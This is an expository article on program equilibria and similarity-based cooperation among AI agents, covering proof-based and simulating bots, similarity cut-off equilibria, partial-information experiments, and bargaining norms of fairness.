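When FairBot meets ε-grounded FairBot, a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates would make FairBot cooperate. ε-grounded FairBot would then cooperate too, since it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both cooperate, as they would if FairBot were playing a copy of itself.

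The argument is even simpler for the program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my co-player cooperates". That statement follows directly from ε-grounded FairBot's code, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem. A plain copier also cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot, because one program with a positive ε is enough to end the chain of simulations.

PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot. The original cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot a fraction ε of the time, so the original PrudentBot would defect against it, leaving it with an average payoff of 1 − ε. Oesterheld suggests a version that requires defection against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is 0.1, this version cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot as long as θ is at most 0.9.

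With that change, any two of the four programs (FairBot, its "if I cooperate" variant, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot) cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with identical code, isn't compatible with any of them. The principals therefore don't have to agree on a method, let alone on identical code. But these results are about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the outcome to aim for is obvious, and they mostly don't account for limits on how long a program can search for proofs.

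### Should a program exploit unconditional cooperators?

Like FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although it would score more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues see this as a missed opportunity. Oesterheld is less sure, because a principal may be using CooperateBot as part of a strategy. For example, the principal could choose at random between CooperateBot and a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. The principal could add a third program that tests how its co-player treats the second, and so on. Defecting against CooperateBot then gains a point if the principal's choice was CooperateBot, but causes the second program to defect if the choice was that program instead.

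Whether to exploit CooperateBot therefore depends on who probably wrote it. Oesterheld guesses that about 30% of the entries in a programming tournament don't work, and he would try to exploit those. He would be more careful against a program written by someone who knows this literature.

Ideally, a program would find out whether its co-player would still cooperate if the program itself defected. It could test this in a repeated game by defecting once, but it can't in a single game. Running the co-player against DefectBot shows only how the co-player treats a different program. Oesterheld mentions adding a rule to ε-grounded FairBot to defect against any program that never looks at its co-player's code, but he considers this a trick, not a real solution. Extra rules also create a problem for programs that rely on proofs because, as Filan pointed out, it is harder to prove that a more complicated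 program will cooperate.

### Code to read or code to run

A simulating program only has to run the other program's code, not reason about it as a proof-based program does. Cooper and colleagues suggest that simulation could therefore work for language models, with principals submitting prompts that the models interpret.

Mutual simulation can take a lot of computing time. At ε = 0.01, two ε-grounded FairBots need an average of 99 simulations for each real decision, and with language models each simulation could mean a full run of a large network. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also lists long running times as a weakness. When Filan called the repeated simulation wasteful, Oesterheld largely agreed, but suggested that software could recognise the pattern and skip it. If both programs are ε-grounded FairBots, every chain of simulations ends in cooperation, so they don't need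 to run one. This shortcut amounts to a small proof. Conversely, Duclaux and colleagues describe a successful simulation as a concrete computational proof of what the simulated program does.

Simulation also requires more than querying a deployed model. ε-grounded FairBot's simulation is reliable because it gives the co-player's program exactly the input that the program receives in the real game. An agent that can only test its co-player from outside may not be able to reproduce that input. Duclaux and colleagues point out that the co-player's principal could then submit a program that behaves well on the test inputs and defects on all others. Testing prevents this only if the co-player can't tell a test from the real interaction.

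## Is it enough to know how similar the other agent is?

An agent often can't read its co-player's code or run it on the exact input it will get in the real game, but it may still learn roughly how similar the two of them are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies the case where this information is a single number that measures how different the two players' policies are. Each principal submits a policy, which is a rule for turning the number into an action or a lottery over actions. Each policy gets its own reading of the number, which may include random error, and the policies then play the base game once.

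If principals 1 and 2 submit policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and the policies receive readings $d_1$ and $d_2$, then principal 1's average payoff is

$$V_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_1\big(\pi_1(d_1),\ \pi_2(d_2)\big)\big].$$

Each reading depends on both policies, so a principal who changes its own policy also changes the other policy's input and possibly its action, as in a program game.

### Setting a cut-off

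The simplest useful policy cooperates if its reading is at or below some cut-off and otherwise defects. Two policies of this kind differ only in their cut-offs, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, so the distance between the cut-offs is a natural measure of difference. Suppose the readings are

$$d_i=|\theta_1-\theta_2|+Z_i,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are separate random errors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

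If both principals set the cut-off at 1, the distance is 0 and no error can push a reading above 1. Both policies always cooperate, and each principal gets 3. Now suppose principal 1 lowers its cut-off to 0.9. This puts the two policies 0.1 apart, so both readings rise by 0.1. Principal 1's policy cooperates if its error is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. The other policy cooperates if its error is at most 0.9, which happens 90% of the time. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns 1 by defecting and 3 from its co-player's cooperation, so principal 1 averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.9, which is 0.1 less than it got with a cut-off of 1.

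Other changes to the cut-off don't pay either:

| Principal 1's cut-off | Its policy cooperates | The other policy cooperates | Principal 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100% | 90% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

A shared cut-off of 1 is therefore an equilibrium, and the paper proves that any lower shared cut-off above 0 is one too. At 0.5, for example, both policies cooperate half the time and each principal gets 2. If both cut-offs are 0 or less, both policies always defect, which is also an equilibrium. The principals still have to find the best of these equilibria, but they all agree on which one it is.

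This scheme needs larger gains from cooperation than CliqueBot does. Lowering a cut-off reduces a policy's own cooperation twice as fast as its co-player's, so the co-player's cooperation has to be worth at least twice what a player gains by defecting. Here it is worth three times that gain. If it were worth only 1.5 times that gain, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma and two CliqueBots would still cooperate, but a player who lowered the cut-off from 1 to 0.9 would gain 0.2 by cooperating less and lose only 0.15 from the co-player's reduced cooperation.

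### What random error does

A tolerant cut-off can sustain cooperation only if there is random error. Suppose there is no error and both cut-offs are 1. If principal 1 lowers its cut-off to 0.49, both readings are 0.51. Its policy then defects while the other still cooperates, and principal 1 gets 4. Without error, only a cut-off of exactly 0 sustains cooperation, and a policy with that cut-off cooperates only with an exact copy. With error, even a small change in one policy makes the other a little less likely to cooperate, so no change is small enough to exploit the other without risk.

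The size of the error doesn't matter in this model. If errors are ten times larger, the principals can make their cut-offs ten times larger and cooperate exactly as often as before.

The shape of the error does matter. If the error follows a bell curve, it has no upper limit, so only a policy that ignores its reading always cooperates. The best reply to that policy is to defect, which rules out full cooperation. With the payoffs used here, a shared cut-off 1.5 standard deviations above the average error is still an equilibrium, and both policies then cooperate 93% of the time. If a co-player's cooperation were worth 2 instead of 3, no shared cut-off above the average error would be stable, and the policies could cooperate at most half the time.

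### What the number has to measure

In principle, two agents that see only a single number for how different they are can sustain any outcome they could sustain by reading each other's code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves this for two-player games, in a folk theorem with the same scope as Tennenholtz's. For each of these outcomes, some measure of difference makes it an equilibrium.

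The theorem holds even if the measure can only be 0 or 1 and both policies receive the same value, so it doesn't depend on encoding the co-player's entire program in the digits of a single number. The proof works like Tennenholtz's, except that each policy checks the measure instead of comparing program texts. If the measure is 0, the policy plays its part in the target outcome, and if it is 1, the policy holds the other player to its floor. The measure is 0 when both principals submit these policies and 1 otherwise.

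However, the proof uses a measure tailored to the target outcome. For example, one target in the Prisoner's Dilemma is for player 1 always to cooperate and player 2 to cooperate two thirds of the time, for payoffs of 2 and about 3.33. The measure then has to give a difference of 0 for two policies that behave differently, and a difference of 1 for player 1's policy and an exact copy of it, so it doesn't measure similarity in any ordinary sense. Under more natural measures, the best equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives both players the same payoff.

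A similarity measure that always gives the same reading is useless, because it adds no equilibria to those of the base game. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under any measure if principals can submit policies that ignore the reading.

Even a sensible measure can fail if it compares the policies in situations that never arise. Suppose each policy cooperates with probability $1-d$ at a reading of $d$, and never cooperates at readings above 1. The measure is the average gap between the two policies' probabilities of cooperating over a range of possible readings, and each reading is this measure plus an error anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Two identical policies therefore only receive readings up to 0.5, and they cooperate 75% of the time.

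A principal who wants to defect more can reduce its policy's cooperation only at the readings that occur. If the measure averages over readings from 0 to 1, this change raises the measured difference enough that the other policy's response removes any gain. If it averages over readings from 0 to 2, the same change raises the measured difference only half as much, and the principal gains by deviating. So a similarity score protects a cooperator less when it includes many comparisons that are irrelevant to the decision.

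### If the co-player might switch too

Kundu and colleagues propose a model for agents that choose an action themselves after learning how similar they are to their co-player. In a game that looks the same to every player, suppose everyone uses strategy $s$. A player who considers switching to $s'$ expects its co-player to make the same switch with probability $b$ and otherwise to stick with $s$. With two players, $s$ is a *b-similarity equilibrium* if no switch looks better:

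$$u(s,s)\ \ge\ b\,u(s',s')+(1-b)\,u(s',s)\quad\text{for every }s',$$

where $u$ is the payoff to the player considering the switch. When $b$ is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When $b$ is 1, it is the best strategy for everyone to share, which is what superrational players would choose.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two defectors get 1 each and two cooperators get 3 each. Suppose that an agent who switches its action expects its co-player to switch too with probability $b$. A defector who switches to cooperation gets 3 if its co-player also switches and 0 if not, so it expects $3b$, which is better than 1 if $b$ is above 1/3. A cooperator who switches to defection expects $b+4(1-b)=4-3b$, which is better than 3 if $b$ is below 1/3. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium when $b$ is above 1/3, and mutual defection is the only one when $b$ is below 1/3. When programs read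 each other's code instead, mutual defection always remains an equilibrium.

The earlier calculation for imperfect copies gave a threshold of 2/3 because it assumed that a co-player who doesn't match the agent does the opposite. Such a co-player defects against a cooperator and cooperates with a defector, so an agent that defects has some chance of getting 4. In Kundu and colleagues' model, a co-player who doesn't switch continues as before, whatever the agent does.

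Both thresholds come from the earlier condition that cooperating must raise the probability that the co-player cooperates by more than 1/3. In the new model, cooperating raises that probability by $b$. In the earlier model, cooperating raises it from $1-p$ to $p$, where $p$ is the probability of a match. This is an increase of $2p-1$, which is above 1/3 when $p$ is above 2/3.

This makes a similarity score ambiguous on its own. An agent told that its co-player is "60% similar" should cooperate if 60% is the probability that the co-player would switch actions if it did, but defect if 60% is the probability of a match and a co-player that doesn't match takes the opposite action. The language models that Kundu and colleagues tested often treated the score as the probability of a match, but usually assumed that a co-player that didn't match would defect, which puts the threshold for cooperating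 at 1/3.

The cut-off game also has this kind of connection. When principal 1 lowered its cut-off from 1 to 0.9, its policy cooperated 20 percentage points less and the other policy 10 points less. The other policy's cooperation fell half as much, as if $b$ were 1/2, which is above the 1/3 needed. But the other policy was responding to the change, whereas in Kundu and colleagues' model nothing has to cause the co-player to switch. They acknowledge that a causal decision theorist would defect at any $b$ if the similarity were a mere correlation. They offer the model mainly as a description of how language models reason, and leave open whether an ideal agent should reason this way.

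### Similarity in other games

Similarity can also help agents choose between equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 5 each if both hunt a stag, a hunter who hunts a stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who hunts a hare always gets 3. Both hunting stags and both hunting hares are Nash equilibria. But if a hare hunter believes the other would also switch with probability $b$, she expects $5b$ from switching to the stag, so both hunting hares is no longer an equilibrium once $b$ is above 3/5.

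In Chicken the change is gradual. With the payoffs used earlier, each driver Dares with probability

$$\frac{1-b}{6(1+b)}.$$

Each driver Dares with probability 1/6 when $b$ is 0, as in the randomised Nash equilibrium, and 1/18 when $b$ is 1/2. When $b$ is 0.9, the probability is 1/114, so the drivers crash about once in 13,000 encounters. They stop Daring completely only when $b$ is 1, because when both Dare very rarely, they hardly ever crash, and a driver who Dares alone still gains.

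Similarity doesn't help in the anti-coordination game, where tossing a coin is still the best strategy the players can share, whatever $b$ is.

### More players

An agent facing several similar agents has to consider whether each of them would switch. Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the players can lose. If every co-player would switch with probability $b$, then in any $b$-similarity equilibrium with $n$ players

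$$u(s,\dots,s)\ \ge\ u(s',\dots,s')-R\,(1-b^{\,n-1}),$$

where $s'$ is any other strategy they could share and $R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. A player who switches to $s'$ expects all the others to do so with probability $b^{n-1}$. In every other case, it gets at most $R$ less than if they had all switched. Since switching doesn't look worthwhile in equilibrium, $s$ can't be worse than $s'$ by more than the bound allows.

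When $b$ is 0.9, two players each lose at most 10% of $R$ compared with the best strategy they could share. The limit rises to 34% each for five players and 61% each for ten. Ten players would need a $b$ of about 0.988 to keep the limit at 10%. The total loss can grow even faster than these limits because it adds up the losses of more players.

This is a worst case, and many games do better. For example, suppose each of $n$ players can keep $1 or put it into a common pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. A player who contributes gets back $1.5/n$ from its own dollar and the same from each other player who follows. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if

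$$\frac{1.5}{n}\big(1+(n-1)b\big)>1.$$

With three players this requires $b$ above 1/2, and with a hundred, above about 0.66. The threshold never exceeds 2/3, however many players join, because a contributor needs only enough others to follow, not all of them.

A single outsider can still prevent full contribution. If two of three players are copies of each other and the third resembles neither, the third expects neither of them to match its choice, so it keeps its dollar.

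### When no strategy is stable

Every game has a Nash equilibrium if players can randomise, but some games have no $b$-similarity equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues show this with a version of the Traveler's Dilemma. Two sellers each choose a whole-number price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2.

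Suppose both choose 5. A seller who considers cutting its price to 4 expects 6 if the other stays at 5 and 4 if the other makes the same cut, or $6-2b$ on average. This is more than 5 if $b$ is below 1/2. Sellers have the same kind of reason to undercut every price above 2. But if both choose 2, a seller who considers jumping to 5 expects $5b$, which is more than 2 if $b$ is above 2/5. When $b$ is between 2/5 and 1/2, the sellers therefore undercut each other down to 2 and then want to jump back to 5. Randomising doesn't help, because some definite price always looks better.

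A wider range of prices makes this worse. If the sellers can charge up to 100, there is no equilibrium for any $b$ between 0.02 and 1/2. Higher similarity solves the problem in this game, and above 2/3 the only equilibrium is for the sellers to charge the highest price.

In other games the problem remains however similar the players are, as long as they aren't exact copies. One example is a version of rock, paper, scissors in which a win gives 2, a loss gives −2, and a tie gives each player 1. If both players choose rock, a player who considers switching to paper expects 2 if the other stays with rock and 1 if the other also switches. Switching therefore looks better than staying whenever the probability $b$ that the other follows is below 1. If both choose at random, settling on one action looks better, because the other may settle on it too and produce a tie.

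Kundu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists in two-player, two-action games that look the same to both players, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. One also exists in two-player games of this kind where the players' payoffs are always equal. In games without an equilibrium, the model doesn't predict what similar agents will do.

### Knowing part of the other program

A similarity score is one form of partial knowledge about another agent. In a model by Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives a list of the programs its co-player might be, with a probability for each. The list could come from testing the co-player or from knowing its model family. If the list always identifies the co-player with certainty, the model is an ordinary program game. If the list is the same whichever program the co-player's principal submits, the principals are effectively playing the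 base game.

DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove that its co-player will cooperate, has to be adapted to use such a list. The adapted version checks each program on the list, adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level of caution. Suppose the list gives an 85% chance that the co-player is another DupocBot and a 15% chance that it is DefectBot, which always defects. The adapted version cooperates at a caution level of 0.8 and defects at 0.9. Unlike the original DupocBot, it can be exploited. At the 0.8 level, it gets 0 if the co-player is DefectBot.

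Some information doesn't help at all. Suppose each principal can always replace its program with one that takes whatever action it wants, without changing the list its co-player receives. The co-player can't detect the change, so it can't punish it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the equilibria in which the principals don't randomise then have exactly the same outcomes as those of the base game.

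For example, suppose agents learn only which model family their co-player belongs to, and a principal can instruct a model from any family to defect. Two agents from the same family are then no better off in the Prisoner's Dilemma than two strangers, unless they treat their own choice as evidence about the other's. The usefulness of the information depends on whether it would change if the co-player were going to defect. In the cut-off game it does change, because any principal who lowers its cut-off from the shared one also raises the other policy's reading.

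### How much information is enough?

Duclaux and colleagues then varied how much information the eight programs from their population simulations had about each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one set of experiments, programs were hard to tell apart if they acted alike against most of the eight, and in the other, if their source code was similar.

The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the co-player's identity that the information removes on average:

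$$t=1-\frac{H(B\mid S)}{\log_2 8}.$$

Here $H(B\mid S)$ is a program's remaining uncertainty, in bits, about its co-player's program $B$ after it receives the signal $S$. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so a transparency of 0.48 means that a program has about 1.4 of those 3 bits.

The researchers worked out the equilibria at every transparency level from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. At each level of caution, full cooperation became an equilibrium at some level of transparency and remained one at every higher level. More cautious programs needed more information:

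| Caution level | Transparency needed when similar behaviour causes confusion | Transparency needed when similar code causes confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual defection was still an equilibrium at every level, so the researchers also simulated which equilibrium a population of programs would reach. As in the earlier simulations, they used *replicator dynamics*, in which more successful programs become more common. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation at or above the thresholds in the table, and nearly all ended in mutual defection below them. The exceptions were in three narrow ranges of low transparency in the behaviour experiments, where the populations cycled and both players cooperated in only about 20% of encounters.

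These thresholds are specific to the eight programs and to the assumption that proofs of a failed search don't fit within the budget. When those proofs were assumed to fit, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, full cooperation was also possible over some ranges of low transparency, became impossible as transparency rose, and then became possible again. More information can therefore remove a cooperative equilibrium as well as create one, because it changes how the programs behave. Duclaux and colleagues don't claim that more transparency generally means more cooperation.

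All the programs in a given experiment also had the same level of caution, and none deliberately imitated DupocBot. If a principal could submit a program that defected but that its co-player couldn't distinguish from DupocBot, the principal would get 4 instead of 3 against a real DupocBot, and cooperation between DupocBots would no longer be an equilibrium.

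## Which outcome do agents that recognise each other reach, and is it fair?

Letting agents read each other's code can add bad equilibria as well as cooperative ones. Suppose each of two players can give up 1 point to make the other lose 2. Neither has a reason to do this, so both get 0 in the only Nash equilibrium. Now suppose each player's principal submits the same program, which harms the other player half the time if the two programs' texts match and every time if they don't. Each principal then averages −1.5, losing 0.5 by harming and 1 by being harmed. A principal who submits anything else is harmed every time and gets −2 at best. Submitting these programs is therefore an equilibrium, although both principals would be better off with the 0 they get in the original game.

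The folk theorem for program games allows this because −1.5 is above each player's floor of −2. As Oesterheld told Filan, being able to observe each other fully can make things worse, because there are many more equilibria to choose from. The programs that Duclaux and colleagues simulated settled on full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they knew enough about one another, but many games lack such an obvious outcome to aim for.

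### When the best equilibrium is an equal one

A similarity score carries less information than source code, which can be an advantage here. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that, under certain conditions, the best equilibrium pays both principals the same. The principals again submit policies with a cut-off, but these can switch between any two strategies. The base game has to meet two conditions:

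- **It is symmetric.** Both players have the same actions, and swapping their actions swaps their payoffs.
- **It is additive.** Each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. Player $i$'s payoff is then $f_i(a)+g_i(b)$, where $a$ is player 1's action and $b$ is player 2's.

The measure of difference has to meet three more:

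- **It treats the players alike.** Swapping the policies doesn't change how the readings are distributed, and neither player gets noisier readings than the other.
- **Copies get the lowest readings.** Nothing a principal submits is more likely to produce a low reading against a policy than a copy of that policy.
- **High readings reveal nothing about the action.** A player can look as different as possible from its co-player whatever it plans to do.

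One equilibrium beats another if it is better for one principal and no worse for the other. The theorem states that both principals get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats. All such equilibria therefore have the same payoffs, because if one gave each principal 3 and another gave each 2.5, the first would beat the second.

The proof considers what happens if the worse-off principal copies the better-off one's policy. Suppose there were an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which player 1 cooperates 70% of the time and player 2 always cooperates. Player 1 would get 3.3 and player 2 would get 2.1. Player 2's principal could instead submit a copy of player 1's policy. Copies get the lowest readings, and player 1's policy cooperates at least as much at low readings as at high ones. Both players would therefore cooperate at least 70% of the time and get at least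 2.4 each. Since player 2's principal gains by copying, the original pair wasn't an equilibrium.

This argument relies on player 1's policy being at least as cooperative at low readings as at high ones. If it were more cooperative at high readings, player 2 would gain instead by defecting while looking as different as possible, which the condition on high readings guarantees it can do.

The paper's counterexamples show why the conditions matter. In one, each player can do nothing, gain 1 point and make the other lose 2, or give up 1 point to make the other lose 5. The similarity measure counts two policies as similar if they have any action in common. Player 1 submits a policy that takes the point if the co-player is dissimilar and inflicts the loss of 5 if the co-player is similar. Player 2 can avoid being similar only by always doing nothing, so player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets −2. Here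 a high similarity reading does reveal the co-player's action, and player 1 threatens to punish player 2 for being similar.

Unequal noise also produces unequal payoffs. Suppose two players cooperate only with exact copies, but player 2 wrongly detects a difference 10% of the time. Player 1 always cooperates while player 2 defects 10% of the time, so player 2 gets 3.1 on average and player 1 gets 2.7. The player with worse information earns more, and neither principal can do better by submitting something else.

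If the game isn't additive, similarity may solve only part of the problem. The paper's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players who both cooperate also play a version of Chicken. Similarity can stop them from defecting, but it doesn't determine who Dares, so one equilibrium has payoffs (3,1) and another has payoffs (1,3).

Filan thought the requirements on the measure were fairly weak, while Oesterheld called the theorem's conditions quite strong. The conditions do seem strong for real interactions, which are rarely both symmetric and additive. Where they hold, the prediction has some experimental support. In the paper's experiment, 28 pairs of neural networks learned to play a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma with a similarity score, and the two players' final payoffs differed by about 0.04 on average. That gap is small, since mutual cooperation was worth 4 more than mutual defection.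 But equal payoffs alone aren't much of an achievement, because two players who always defect also get them. The theorem describes only the best equilibrium, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium too.

### Choosing alike in Chicken and on the pavement

Chicken isn't additive, because Daring gains a player 2 if the other driver swerves and loses it 10 if the other driver Dares. Even so, two drivers who know that they will choose alike can work out what to do. If each Dares with probability $p$, and they randomise independently, each driver's average payoff is

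$$3(1-p)^2+6p(1-p)-9p^2=3-12p^2.$$

Each driver's expected payoff is highest when $p$ is 0, so both swerve and get 3. In the randomised Nash equilibrium, each gets about 2.67 on average, and they crash in one of every 36 encounters. Choosing alike is therefore safer and better for both, and it treats them equally. No other outcome has a higher total payoff, since the drivers get 6 between them whether both swerve or exactly one Dares.

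That last fact depends on the payoffs. If a lone Darer got 7 instead of 5, the drivers would get a total of 8 whenever exactly one of them Dared, so taking turns would give each an average of 4. Drivers who have to use the same probability would get at most about 3.07 each, by Daring one time in 14.

The anti-coordination game is even harder for copies. If each chooses A with probability $p$, they choose differently with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/2. The outcome is fair because both players get the same average payoff. But that payoff is at most 1/2, while both would get 1 if they chose differently every time.

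### Giving copies different roles

Copies can do better if a signal gives them different instructions, as a traffic light does when it shows green to one road and red to the other. One copy then chooses A and the other chooses B, and both get 1. A coin that both can see isn't enough, because two copies that both follow the rule "A on heads, B on tails" will still choose the same action.

A traffic light also works in the version of Chicken where a lone Darer gets 7. The light shows green to one driver, who Dares, and red to the other, who swerves. Neither gains by disobeying, because the driver who sees red would get −9 instead of 1, and the driver who sees green would get 3 instead of 7. If each driver is equally likely to see green, neither has an advantage before the light appears and each expects 4, although one ends up with more than the other.

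A label, such as the player numbers that Tennenholtz's programs receive, can replace the light. A serial number or the programs' order of arrival would also work, as long as both players know it and use it in the same way. Copies have an advantage here, because two copies given the same list of labels would probably pick the same one, while two strangers might rely on different labels. In Chicken, though, a permanent label would always favour the same player, so somebody would have to reassign it at random to keep the arrangement fair.

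Without a label or a signal to tell them apart, players have to randomise to create a difference. Repeated coin tosses soon produce one, but in a single encounter the players get only one try.

The same difficulty arises for players that learn. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (2026) considers a game with two mirror-image equilibria. In each, one player cooperates more and the other earns more. The paper changes how the players' learning steps respond to their situation, so that one equilibrium attracts them and the other repels them. They then settle on the chosen equilibrium, but someone still has to choose it, for example by deciding which player concedes.

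### What counts as fair when the players' positions differ?

Labels and lotteries work well in symmetric games because there is little dispute about what would be fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, illustrate this with Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, the one who prefers Bach gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose different concerts, both get 0. Tossing a public coin to choose the concert gives each an average of 2.5. The coin is the best choice under any impartial standard, meaning one that doesn't depend on which player is which.

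Suppose instead that the payoffs are (4,1) if both players go to Bach and (2,2) if both go to Stravinsky. Bach gives the larger total, Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, and choosing between them with a fair coin gives the largest product of the two players' average payoffs. Stastny and colleagues call a conflict between such standards *normative disagreement*. If two agents follow different standards, they may go to different concerts and get nothing.

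Economists have proposed several rules for choosing a fair agreement. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be what the players get without an agreement, and let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the most each could get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than having none. The *Nash bargaining solution*, which is a different idea from Nash equilibrium, picks the agreement with the largest value of

$$(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2).$$

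The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* picks the best agreement that gives both players the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

$$\frac{u_1-d_1}{m_1-d_1}=\frac{u_2-d_2}{m_2-d_2}.$$

The *egalitarian solution* makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. A utilitarian just picks the largest total. If Bach pays (6,1), Stravinsky pays (2,2), no agreement pays (0,0) and the players can use a lottery to choose the concert, all four rules give different answers:

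| Rule | Chance of Bach | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 6 | 1 |
| Nash | 75% | 5 | 1.25 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 57% | 4.29 | 1.43 |
| Egalitarian | 0% | 2 | 2 |

Each of these solutions can be defended. The egalitarian solution depends on the units in which the players' payoffs are measured, while the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't. Doubling player 2's payoffs from 1 and 2 to 2 and 4 would leave its preferences unchanged but raise the egalitarian chance of Bach from 0 to 1/3. This is a serious drawback when the two agents' payoffs have no common unit, but less serious when both are in dollars.

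Removing options that neither player would use can change the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution but not the Nash solution. Suppose a new rule forbids lotteries that give Bach more than a 75% chance. The Nash solution stays at 75%, because it didn't use any of the forbidden lotteries. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution drops from 57% to 46%, because player 1's highest possible payoff falls from 6 to 5. One can argue that unused options should make no difference, or that player 1 has a stronger claim when it gives up the chance of a 6 than when it gives up the chance of a 5.

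Even players who accept the same rule may disagree about what happens without an agreement. The table assumes both would get nothing. But player 1 can secure 1.5 on average by randomising, whatever player 2 does, and player 2 can secure about 0.67. If they measure their gains from these guaranteed amounts, the Nash solution gives Bach a 60% chance instead of 75%.

Assuming that a society of agents settles on whichever norm is easiest to maintain doesn't single out one rule either. *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) studies a model where agents can impose outcomes that violate a norm, but incur costs when they do. Depending on the technological assumptions, the norm that is easiest to sustain can be the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money.

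Two agents could be alike in almost every respect and still apply different rules for choosing an outcome. The copying argument fails in an asymmetric game, because player 2 can't put itself in player 1's position by submitting player 1's policy. Two exact copies with the same instructions would presumably apply the same rule. But if they work for different principals, player 1's principal has a reason to ask for the utilitarian rule and player 2's principal has a reason to ask for the egalitarian one.

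An exception arises when the same agents meet many times and are equally likely to be in either position each time. Their situation is then symmetric again before they know their positions. Each averages 3.5 per encounter under the utilitarian rule and 2 under the egalitarian one, so both should prefer the utilitarian rule.

The claim that recognition leads to fair outcomes is well supported only when the players' situations are symmetric, either in the game itself or because chance decides who gets which position. In other games, standards of fairness can still rule out some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between payoffs of (15,10) and (1,11). No impartial standard favours (1,11), which has a lower total, more inequality and a lower payoff for the worse-off player. But several defensible outcomes often remain, and the agents' similarity doesn't determine which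 one they reach.

### Refusing unfair offers just often enough

An agent that accepts any deal better than nothing gives its co-player a reason to demand nearly everything, but if it refuses every unfair deal, it loses what it could have gained from agents that honestly disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggests a compromise in which an agent accepts less than its fair share only if the other agent also gets less than it would have got from a fair deal.

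His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played four times, where mutual defection throughout gives (8,8) and mutual cooperation throughout gives (12,12). Suppose you consider (12,12) fair and the other agent considers (11,13) fair. If you agreed to (11,13), agents would have a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favour themselves. But you can safely agree to something like (10,11), which is better than (8,8) for both and still gives the other agent less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing with you.

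A later version of the idea uses randomness. Suppose one agent proposes how to split $10, both get nothing if the other refuses, and the agent that has to respond considers $5 each fair. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability just below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than $5, so the unfair offer doesn't pay. In general, the responder accepts an offer of $x$ dollars, where $x$ is below 5, with a probability just below

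$$\frac{5}{10-x}.$$

The responder therefore accepts an offer of $1 slightly less than 5/9 of the time. It earns more on average than it would by refusing all unfair offers, and the proposer still does best by offering $5.

The same method works in Chicken. If both drivers consider mutual swerving fair, each expects 3. A driver that meets a committed Darer can swerve with a probability just below 6/7. The Darer then averages slightly less than 3 and would have done better by swerving. But if this deterrent fails, the drivers crash in about one encounter in seven, and the driver using it averages about −0.43.

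The method must start from a standard of fairness, which Yudkowsky deliberately leaves open. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises his proposal by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, but it also takes each player's view of fairness as given. The responder must know enough about the other agent's payoffs to calculate the right probability. It must also consider the other agent's alternatives, since a proposer that can make the same offer to someone else loses little from a refusal.

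A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed giving each agent what the other considers its fair share. With the two views above, this gives payoffs of (11,12), better for both than (10,11). Neither agent's own view affects its own payoff, so neither gains by claiming more. Another commenter objected that neither loses anything by claiming that the other deserves less, so even a slightly spiteful agent would do so. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by lowering an agent's payoff the further it moves from what the other considers fair. This is less efficient, but it gives each agent a definite reason to be reasonable.

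### When beliefs have to match too

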